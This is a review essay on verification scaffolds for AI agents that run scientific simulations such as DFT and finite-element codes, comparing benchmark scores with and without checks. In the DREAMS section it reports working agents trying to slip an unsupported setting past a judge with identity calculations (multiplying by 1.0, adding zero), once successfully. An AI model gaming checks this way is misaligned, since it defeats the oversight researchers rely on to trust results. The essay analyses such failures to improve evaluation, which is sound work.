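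The claim that silent failures fell from 42% to 1.5% is less convincing. Without the Judge Agent, the system got 5 of the 12 development problems (42%) wrong. Yang gives the same rate for all 134 cases, which would be 56 failures. The development problems and outside tasks account for at most 39 of these, so at least 17 would have to come from the 50 adversarial inputs that Yang wrote to test the system's limits. The supplementary tables don't include results for those inputs without the Judge Agent.

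The 1.5% figure is based on two undetected failures in 134 cases, but the list of adversarial inputs includes three, which would make it 2.2%. Neither percentage estimates how often a user would encounter undetected failures, because the 134 cases include inputs chosen to be difficult and the problems Yang used to design the checks.

The paper has other contradictions. One table reports error limits for none of the 12 development problems without the Judge Agent, while another reports them for an average of 6.8. The underlying model is Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the main text but Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the supplement.

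Yang, the paper's only author, founded the company that develops the system. In the one replication reported, three unnamed researchers at US universities reran the 12 development problems and got similar results. They started from finished problem files, so they didn't test whether the system could interpret a request. They also didn't repeat the comparison on the 72 outside tasks, whose result most needs independent confirmation.

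Even a reliable replication might not apply to agents that use established solvers. Yang's Execute Agent writes its own solver and can choose an unstable method. These gates catch that error, but they would miss an input mistake such as the wrong stiffness for the steel bar.

### A model that reviews each completed DFT step

The Judge Agent decides mostly before the run, but a calculation can also show that the plan is unsuitable. *AutoDFT* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026; a different Yang) describes a system that reconsiders its plan after every step of a VASP calculation. For example, if a thin film of nickel turns out to be magnetic, the later steps need settings that allow for magnetism.

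AutoDFT first lists the steps without numerical settings, then chooses the settings for each step based on the results so far. One agent handles failed calculations. When a calculation converges, a language model called the Step Reflector examines the energies, forces, symmetry and warnings. It can accept the result, have the step rerun with stricter settings, or change the remaining plan by adding, dropping or replacing steps.

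Using Gemini 3.1 Pro, the system solved 31 of 34 benchmark tasks with the Step Reflector and 28 without it. The researchers report repeated runs for four other configurations, but not for the version without the Step Reflector.

| Configuration | Tasks solved | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Plan from a model, settings from templates | 75.5% | 1.7 points |
| Plan and all settings from one model call | 76.5% | 2.9 points |
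| The same, with a model repairing failures | 81.4% | 4.5 points |
| Complete AutoDFT | 91.2% | 0 |
| AutoDFT without the Step Reflector | 82.4% | Not reported |

The three lost tasks amount to 8.8 percentage points, about twice the run-to-run standard deviation of the configuration with model repair. If the version without the Reflector varies as much, the difference is suggestive but could still be partly chance. A task-by-task comparison is no stronger, because a two-sided sign test would give p = 0.25 even if the three lost tasks were the only ones whose outcome changed.

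It is also harder to credit the Reflector with all three tasks because only 2 of the 31 successful runs involved a repair after a failure, an early stop or a change of plan. Changes of plan therefore can't explain the whole difference. Requests to repeat a step, which the count doesn't list, might explain the rest, but so might ordinary variation.

The benchmark counts a task as solved when its output converges and passes validation checks, so the ablation provides little evidence about silent errors. The researchers tested accuracy separately on 20 materials from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated properties. Although GPT-5.2 had solved the most benchmark tasks (32 of 34), it had the largest average band-gap error on the 16 materials for which all three models produced results, at 0.80 eV, compared with 0.46 eV for Gemini and 0.30 eV for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

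These errors are large given that the reference values came from the same physical approximation. The Step Reflector was active in all of these runs but didn't prevent the errors. Co-authors with DFT expertise also inspected 20 of its outputs and found no clear scientific errors. Yang and colleagues don't treat this informal inspection as evidence of expert-level judgement.

### Checking the source of every number

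A reviewer that sees only the finished result may not know where the result's inputs came from. The system in *DREAMS* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) therefore records the source of every number its agents use in Quantum ESPRESSO. When an agent passes a value to a tool, it must name the earlier result that supplied the value and justify the choice.

Fixed code checks that the named source exists and that the two values match. A language model then judges each setting separately, and a second call judges whether the settings make sense together. Before the system accepts a report, another judge traces the report's claims back through all the calculations behind them. The working agents use Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the judges use the stronger Claude Opus 4.8.

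In the most detailed example, the agents had to compare the energy of a carbon monoxide molecule above a single atom on a platinum surface with its energy in a hollow between atoms. They first tested the energy cutoff, which limits how finely the program can describe the electrons. The result had not converged at 80 rydbergs, the highest value tried, so the selection tool did not recommend a cutoff.

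The agents still tried to get a cutoff of 80 rydbergs accepted, by passing the number through a calculation that returned it unchanged. When a model judge rejected this, the working agent asked, "does the tool check for MATHEMATICAL identity or only SYNTACTIC identity?" It then multiplied the number by 1.0, and the judge rejected that too. A later test of cutoffs up to 100 rydbergs gave a properly converged value of 95.

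During development, an agent had successfully used the same trick by adding zero to an unsupported value. The record contained a real calculation and its output, so a check for a registered source alone would have passed it. The developers could write a rule that rejects any calculation whose output equals its input, but an agent could then evade the rule by changing the last digit.

The model judges were less consistent about the empty space above the surface. An agent proposed 12 ångströms, a value that no test had established. One judge rejected it, then accepted it when the agent argued that earlier calculations had used the same value. The agents ran the final calculations, and the report judge rejected the result because of that setting. A new test showed that 12 ångströms had been adequate, although 10 would have required less computation, and the agents repeated the final calculations.

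The last rejection correctly identified the missing evidence but wrongly flagged the number. In another case, a judge warned about how many atomic layers to hold fixed, and the supervising agent dismissed the warning as a false alarm. The system therefore still relies on one of its working agents to decide whether some warnings matter.

The final energy difference was within 2 meV of a human expert's. Without the safety checks, the system reached a nearly correct answer even though only 81% of its essential steps succeeded. With the checks, every essential step passed verification, but the system used about 13 times as many input tokens. The checks thus made the system's steps much easier to trust but did not greatly change its answer. Wang and colleagues say that the checks do not establish that a result is physically correct.

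### Fixed code or a model's judgement

DREAMS and the Judge Agent both have something called a judge, but they check very differently. Yang describes the Judge Agent's gates as fixed logic that doesn't depend on the language model, so the working agent can't change their result by arguing. But the gates check a file that a language model wrote from the request, so they miss any misreading of the request that still gives a consistent problem.

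A model judge can read the request and take the purpose of a calculation into account, since a coarse setting may be fine for a first trial but wrong for a final result. This flexibility also makes its judgments less consistent. In DREAMS, one judge accepted a setting because of the working agent's explanation, and another later rejected it on much the same facts.

The coder–tester experiment limits this kind of persuasion by hiding the coder's source code and conversation from the tester. It also sensibly divides the checking between a model, which decides what to test and works out the expected answer, and fixed code, which runs each test on every later version. The tester could still delete an inconvenient test, so a stricter scaffold might require a reason or a second opinion first.

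Combining fixed code with a model's judgement seems better than relying on either alone, although the evidence is indirect. The compulsory check in the CAD experiment used both and sharply cut silent failures. Verification added little in the data-preparation experiment, which relied mostly on a model reading the answer, and the fixed behavioural checks on factory models missed nearly all misreadings of the request.

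Using fixed code before calling a model also reduces cost. AutoDFT's monitor applies simple rules to a running calculation every ten minutes, and calls a model only when a rule flags a problem or after every five checks. A typical calculation needs about 50 rule checks but only one to four model calls. When the solver is expensive, even frequent model calls can be a small part of the total cost. The full AutoDFT system used about 33,000 more tokens per task than the version with a fixed plan and model repair. Those extra tokens cost roughly $0.40, while the DFT calculations cost about $45. When calculations are this expensive, a false alarm that makes the agent repeat one can cost far more than the model call that raised it.

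## Capability measured with and without verification scaffolds

An agent's benchmark score depends on both the model and its scaffold, which many papers call a harness. To measure what a verification scaffold adds, an evaluator needs four numbers for each model. The bare score is the model's score with basic tools and no added checks. The scaffolded score is the same model's score on the same tasks with the checks in place, and the gain is the scaffolded score minus the bare score. The audited score counts a run as zero if it is invalid, for instance because the solver never completed the calculation, even if the answer looks right.

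A check helps only a model that makes the error it detects, so a scaffold can raise some models' scores more than others' and change their ranking. Suppose model A scores 70 and model B scores 60, and B loses 15 points to unit mistakes that A never makes. A unit check that lets B fix all of them puts B ahead, 75 to 70. A may also lose a few points to false alarms.

*SciWorkBench* (2026), a benchmark of real scientific workflows, tested four models in both Claude Code and Codex, two commercial coding scaffolds. Neither scaffold was better for all four. One model, Seed2.1 Pro, scored higher with Codex in biology and in chemistry and materials, but higher with Claude Code in physics.

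How much model rankings change between scaffolds depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely scaffolds agree when ranking the same models, with 1 meaning full agreement. Agreement was 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce published computational results, and 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark, though the second figure is very uncertain (95% interval 0.004 to 0.58). *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites Ndzomga's comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which absolute scores became harder to predict but the rank order stayed stable.

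Small samples can make the effect of changing scaffolds look dramatic. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), GPT-4o tied for second among three models with one scaffold, but with another its score fell by 0.267 and it came last. Judging by the published scores, the models were tested on only 15 tasks, so the fall amounts to four tasks.

### A near-bare agent and a bundled scaffold

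*DFT-Agent Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; a different Liu from the first author of *Crucible*) made this kind of comparison for DFT. The main set has 245 Quantum ESPRESSO tasks of four kinds: relaxing a crystal to its natural shape and size, computing its electronic structure, calculating its energy at several volumes, and finding its elastic tensor, which describes how it resists stretching and shearing. A smaller exploratory set covers magnetic materials.

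The reference answers come from the team's own converged calculations. Where public values exist, the team checked that its answers agreed with them to within about 1%. A submitted answer earns full credit if its error is small, and the credit falls to zero as the error reaches the tolerance.

The near-bare agent had four tools, which let it write a file, run a command, read output and submit a result. The bundled scaffold had tools that checked Quantum ESPRESSO inputs, notes on DFT practice, a sub-agent for calculations that failed to converge, and a verifier that acted as a gate. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 each ran with both setups.

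The cleanest result comes from 100 tasks that the team reran with fixed code. DeepSeek's average score was 0.71 with the near-bare agent and 0.88 with the bundle. Opus also scored 0.88 with the bundle, but the team didn't rerun its near-bare version, so its gain of 0.10 is relative to older runs.

These gains of 0.17 and 0.10 don't show that the bundle helped DeepSeek more. The near-bare agent looks better in the older runs because the team kept the best of several attempts on some tasks. Compared with its own older runs, DeepSeek gained 0.09, about the same as Opus.

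The team chose the 100 tasks in advance as a diagnostic set, not a random sample. The released files describe them as relaxations and electronic-structure tasks. The full pool of runs shows where the bundle helped.

| Task | Change for DeepSeek | Change for Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Relaxation | No clear change | −0.06 |
| Energy at several volumes | No clear change | No clear change |
| Electronic structure | +0.08 | +0.11 |
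| Elastic tensor | +0.22 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Relaxation of magnetic materials | +0.17 | +0.17 |

The near-bare agent already scored above 0.9 on most relaxation and volume tasks, so the bundle had little room to improve those scores. Scores on individual tasks also vary between runs. When Liu and colleagues repeated electronic-structure runs with the same model and agent, the scores had an average standard deviation of 0.15, which is larger than either model's gain on those tasks.

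### The stress-sign error

The elastic-tensor tasks show how the same scaffold can help one model and not another. An elastic constant is the stress produced by a small strain, divided by that strain. If an agent stretches a crystal by 0.5% along one axis and the true constant is 160 GPa, the crystal is under 0.8 GPa of tension. Textbooks count tension as positive, but Quantum ESPRESSO follows the sign convention for pressure and prints tension as negative, so an agent that divides the printed number by the strain gets −160 GPa.

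With the near-bare agent, DeepSeek's fitting code repeatedly made this kind of sign error, with correct magnitudes but inverted signs, and its average score was 0.18. With the bundle, which used a fixed procedure for applying the strains, DeepSeek's score rose to 0.40. Opus got the signs right and scored 0.62 with the near-bare agent and 0.59 with the bundle.

A check could catch this error without a reference value. Slightly deforming a stable crystal raises its energy, so all the eigenvalues of its elastic tensor must be positive. Inverting every sign makes them all negative. On these tasks, such a check would be valuable for DeepSeek but would not help Opus.

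Liu and colleagues think the fixed procedure may have prevented the sign error, but they can't attribute the gain to it because they turned on the whole bundle at once. Nobody has tested the bundle's parts separately, so the verifier's contribution is unknown. The team did separately test an optional memory of earlier tasks, which was off in the 100-task experiment, and found no detectable benefit in 21 comparisons.

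The bundle's remaining failures on elastic tensors came from runs that used up their budget before completing all the strains. Both agents were nominally allowed up to 100 turns, but in the released files the bundled agent defaults to 60 turns and a smaller output limit. The researchers hadn't determined whether the older runs used those defaults. If those runs did, the comparison may understate what the bundle can do.

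### Correct-looking answers that failed the audit

Liu and colleagues also audited every run. A run scored zero unless Quantum ESPRESSO had run for a plausible length of time without network access and every required calculation had finished with a completion marker. For example, an agent that fitted a curve through seven volumes when only three of the seven calculations had finished would score zero, even if its result fell within the tolerance.

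The audit voided 26 of 1,648 runs (1.6%), at the same rate for both agents. Most of the voided runs had given good answers, with 20 scoring at least 0.85 before the audit. Six were relaxations in which Opus with the bundle had earned full marks but named the wrong output log. A user who only wants the number would call those six false alarms, but someone who has to trace the number back to a calculation might not.

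On relaxations of simple crystals, with both models combined, the voided runs were enough to change which agent came out ahead.

| | Near-bare agent | Bundled scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Average score before the audit | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Average score after the audit | 0.96 | 0.91 |

The audit tests whether an answer has the required evidence, not whether the answer is right. It can't detect the stress-sign error because the calculations behind the answer did run and finish.

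An agent can also score zero despite good judgement. In one of the 100 tasks, which involves cobalt oxide, the chosen DFT approximation distorts the crystal in a way that a standard correction removes. The bundled agent refused to submit the distorted structure. Liu and colleagues consider the refusal physically sound, but it scored zero because the reference answer contains the same distortion.

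### One response or a coding agent

The finite-element study by Hamdi and colleagues allows a similar comparison for six models. Each model first attempted 17 tasks by writing its programs in a single response, without running them, and then attempted the same tasks in SimpleAgent and OpenHands. The table gives the average success rate and Pass^3 as percentages.

| Model | Success, single response | Success, SimpleAgent | Success, OpenHands | Pass^3, single response | Pass^3, SimpleAgent | Pass^3, OpenHands |
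|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 | 65.9 | 77.1 | 78.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 | 52.4 | 64.1 | 72.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 | 42.9 | 57.1 | 30.6 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 | 42.9 | 41.2 | 42.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 | 38.8 | 38.2 | 37.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 | 14.1 | 53.5 | 27.1 |

DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its success rate in SimpleAgent and moved from last place to fourth, but in OpenHands it gained much less and stayed last. Kimi K3 gained ten points in SimpleAgent and lost almost ten in OpenHands. GPT-5.6 Luna's Pass@3 (the share of tasks solved at least once in three attempts) rose from 70.6% to 80.6% in SimpleAgent, but its Pass^3 (the share solved in all three) hardly changed in either SimpleAgent or OpenHands.

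Across the 102 combinations of six models and 17 tasks, SimpleAgent raised the number of successes in 41, including ten that had started from zero, and lowered it in 12. OpenHands raised it in 31 and lowered it in 18. Many of the small declines could be due to chance. A model with a true success rate of 60% on a task in both settings would still do worse in the second set of five attempts 37% of the time.

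A fall from five successes to none is much harder to explain by chance, and it happened twice in OpenHands. Kimi K3 used up its token budget in all five attempts at one of the tasks on separating surfaces. Luna submitted five wrong programs for a vibrating solid, although it had solved the same task in all five single-response attempts.

The average score also hides what happens to the runs that fail. Over all six models, the published counts give the following outcomes.

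| Outcome, of 510 runs | Single response | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct program | 301 | 355 | 322 |
| Wrong program | Up to 209 | 146 | 103 |
| No submission | Not reported separately | 9 | 85 |

SimpleAgent solved more tasks, but OpenHands delivered fewer wrong programs, and a smaller share of its submissions were wrong (24% compared with 29%). Some of that advantage comes from runs that ended without an answer. The fall from 209 wrong programs also doesn't measure a reduction in silent errors, because some of the single-response programs would have crashed when run.

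Neither comparison isolates the effect of verification, because both scaffolds also let the models run their code, and OpenHands gave them more tools than SimpleAgent. Some OpenHands runs downloaded material from the public repository of an earlier version of the benchmark. OpenHands cost more for every model. For example, Opus 5's 85 runs cost about $74 in OpenHands and $39 in SimpleAgent.

*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that, for general coding agents, changing the scaffold shifted a model's pass rate by at most eight percentage points, but tokens used per solved task differed by up to a factor of 40.

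### A study that attributes performance to the model

Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026), in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, ran agents more than 25,000 times in eight domains, including molecular simulation with LAMMPS, chemical synthesis planning and the identification of unknown compounds. In their analysis, the model's reasoning ability accounts for 41.4% of the explained variance in success and the scaffold for 1.5%. Most of the rest comes from the task's domain and difficulty. The scaffold's small share seems to contradict the large gains in the ablations.

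The study used three models, GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, and two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. In ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and its tool calls in one stream of text. In structured tool calling, it sends each call through a separate interface. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* describes the difference as whether the agent has to explain its approach before and after using a tool.

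Neither scaffold has a verification gate, a reviewer or a repair loop, so the 1.5% is the effect of exchanging one minimal scaffold for another. Ríos-García and colleagues acknowledge that their scores show what minimal scaffolds achieve. This comparison is therefore not enough to support their claim that scaffold engineering alone cannot repair the agents' reasoning.

The small average effect also conceals a large one. The table averages the published scores over the 17 combinations of domain and difficulty.

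| Model | ReAct | Structured tool calling |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| GPT-4o | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.04 | 0.32 |

Compared with ReAct, structured tool calling slightly lowered the scores of two models and raised GPT-OSS from last place to second. On the task of placing a molecule on a catalyst surface, GPT-OSS scored 0.00 with ReAct and 1.00 with tool calling. Across the six averages, the model accounts for 77% of the variance, the particular pairing of model and scaffold for 18%, and the scaffold's average effect for 5%.

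None of the eight statistical models that Ríos-García and colleagues tried has a term for that pairing. Their preferred model also fits separate effects of knowledge and reasoning for each of 16 combinations of domain and difficulty, which is enough to fit almost any difference between three AI models, but it fits only one scaffold effect across all 16. This only partly explains the scaffold's small share, which was still below 4% in two other versions where its effect could vary with the domain or the difficulty.

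GPT-OSS's problem was probably formatting. About 41% of its runs contained malformed responses, such as a missing closing tag, compared with 0.5% for Claude, and the researchers deliberately added no retry or repair. PRVR's more tolerant parsing handled a similar problem in data preparation. A few lines of code might therefore fix some of what the analysis counts as a weakness of the model.

In 68% of the runs whose reasoning the study's team analysed, the agent obtained a result and then failed to use it. A model labelled these runs, and its labels agreed well with those of human experts on a sample. An agent that ignores its own evidence may also ignore a warning from a check, which is a reason to stop the agent from continuing when a check fails.

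### Why both results can be right

The share of variance attributed to the model or the scaffold depends on which models and scaffolds are compared. Suppose two models score 20 and 80, and a better scaffold adds 10 points to each. The model then accounts for 97% of the variance and the scaffold for 3%. If the models score 70 and 80 instead, model and scaffold each account for 50%, although the scaffold still adds 10 points. Ríos-García and colleagues compared models that differed widely and scaffolds that differed little, whereas ablations usually hold the model fixed and make large changes to the scaffold.

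*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) varies both the model and the scaffold in an agent that estimates a battery's parameters by running a simulator repeatedly. With the complete scaffold, the average error was 30% for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, 4.0% for one with 14 billion and 3.3% for one with 32 billion. For the largest model, removing only the scaffold's memory of earlier rounds raised the error to 33%, and removing only its notes on battery physics raised it to 5.4%. Either the model or the scaffold can look decisive, depending on which comparison a paper reports. The test used only eight cases.

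How much a scaffold can improve a model's pass rate also depends on the rate without it. In the LatticeMind ablation by Vegh and colleagues, the model alone passed none of its 69 runs, so the scaffold could add up to 1.0, whereas a model that starts at 0.95 can gain at most 0.05. Ríos-García and colleagues partly avoid this ceiling by using log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), in which a rise from 0.95 to 0.98 counts almost as much as one from 0.71 to 0.88.

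The build-and-run gate tested by Pernas-Álvarez and Crespo-Pereira blocked no runs, so removing it could not change an outcome. A null result like this does not show whether a gate that does block runs would affect outcomes.

### Revealed ability or supplied ability

Suppose a scaffold raises a model's score from 50 to 80. The model may already have been able to do the work but made avoidable mistakes, so its score without the scaffold understated its ability. Simple checks should then also help it with an unfamiliar solver. Alternatively, the checks may contain knowledge that the model lacked, so the added ability came from whoever wrote them. Somebody would then have to write new checks for each solver, and the gain would be weak evidence of the model's own ability.

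The CAD experiment favours the first interpretation. The agents had to measure their parts but were not told whether the parts were correct. They still solved more tasks, so the models could evidently correct many parts once they had to inspect them.

*ReCreate* (2026) offers another argument for hidden ability. One model attempted the same set of software problems with five scaffolds. The best scaffold solved 147 problems and the five together solved 184, but all five solved the same problem in only 52 cases. The paper treats the 37 problems that the best scaffold missed and another solved as ability that better scaffolds could recover. This may overestimate that ability, because agents' results vary from run to run. Five attempts with a single scaffold would also solve more problems than one attempt, so the comparison needs that control.

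The carbon-storage experiment in *Reliability by Architecture* favours the second reading, since the model's runs became acceptable only when prewritten code did some of the calculations.

In *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026), other models, including stronger ones, studied a set of reasoning tasks and wrote scaffolds for GPT-5.4-mini to run in. GPT-5.4-mini scored higher with a scaffold than without one in all 72 runs, by 0.275 on average. Its best score was 0.912, compared with about 0.49 without a scaffold. The paper recommends moving any part of a task with a provable answer into the scaffold. The small model still had to do the rest, so the results also depend on its own ability.

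*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) argues that a model may be able to carry out every step that a scaffold requests and still be unable to represent the whole computation by itself. In that case, the model needs the scaffold to combine the steps.

### Tests that could tell them apart

The bare agent should get the same number of tokens, solver runs and retries as the scaffolded one. This rules out the simplest alternative explanation for a gain, that the scaffold only allowed more attempts. *Mingbird* (2026), a comparison of scaffolds for small models, fixes budgets this way. In DFT-Agent Bench, keeping the best of several older runs closed about half of DeepSeek's gap on the 100 tasks (0.08 of 0.17). However, a grader with access to the answers picked the best run, which a user could not do, and the older runs may have differed in other ways.

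A second test varies how much knowledge the check contains. For the stress-sign error, researchers could give DeepSeek one of three kinds of help:

- a general instruction to check whether each result is physically possible
- an expert's rule that the eigenvalues of the elastic tensor must be positive
- fixed code that converts the stress to the right sign

If the general instruction is enough, the model could already find and repair the error. If the model succeeds only when given the expert's rule, it could repair the error but not find it. If only the fixed code works, the scaffold supplied the missing step. Nobody seems to have run this experiment on a scientific solver.

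Results are harder to interpret when the scaffold is removed after the agent has succeeded. The model's weights don't change between runs, so switching off the checks just measures the score without the scaffold again. The test is informative if the agent can keep something from its successes, such as its own notes, and then has to solve new tasks without the checks. If it does well, it no longer depends on the scaffold.

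*Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds* uses a stronger version, which trains a model of the same size to reproduce the combined output of the original model and the scaffold. Success would show that the model can learn the ability, but not that it had the ability before training.

Ríos-García and colleagues replayed part of an earlier successful run before the agent began. In workflow tasks such as building a machine-learning pipeline, just one or two good steps raised the success rate, which suggests that the model could do the rest. When the agent had to identify an unknown compound or plan a synthesis, it improved only after receiving nearly the whole solution. General checks would therefore probably help less with these tasks than with workflow tasks, but replayed steps aren't checks, so a direct test could show otherwise.

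### What an evaluation should report

For each model, the report should give the bare score and the scaffolded score on the same tasks, with repeated runs and the estimated uncertainty in the gain. An average gain over several models can mislead. In Ríos-García and colleagues' study, the average change from ReAct to tool calling was 0.07, which was not representative of any of the three models.

Wrong answers, withheld answers and runs that exhausted their budget need separate counts. If an audit voids runs, readers need the scores from before and after the audit and the reason for each void, so they can tell a missing calculation from a misnamed log file.

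A report on a scaffold should also include how often each check fired and how many of its flags were correct. Removing components one at a time would show which ones matter. It would help to know who wrote the checks and whether they had seen the test tasks, because a rule written after studying failures on those tasks may work much less well on new tasks.

Reports of capability scores should include token use, waiting time and the full specification of the scaffold, as Vats and Golev recommend. For scientific software, they should also include the solver's computing time.

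*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (2026) proposes reporting scores at increasing levels of guidance instead of a single score, from an open instruction, through a list of skills, to a fully scripted pipeline. The open instruction tests whether the agent can find a method, and the scripted pipeline tests whether it can carry one out. For verification, the equivalent levels would run from no checks, through general instructions and compulsory measurements, to expert-written rules.

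The number of scaffolds to test depends on the claim. Someone choosing an agent for a laboratory needs results for the specific model and scaffold they would use together. For a claim about the model itself, *Agent Evaluation Reliability* recommends running the model in several scaffolds and reporting how much the conclusions change.
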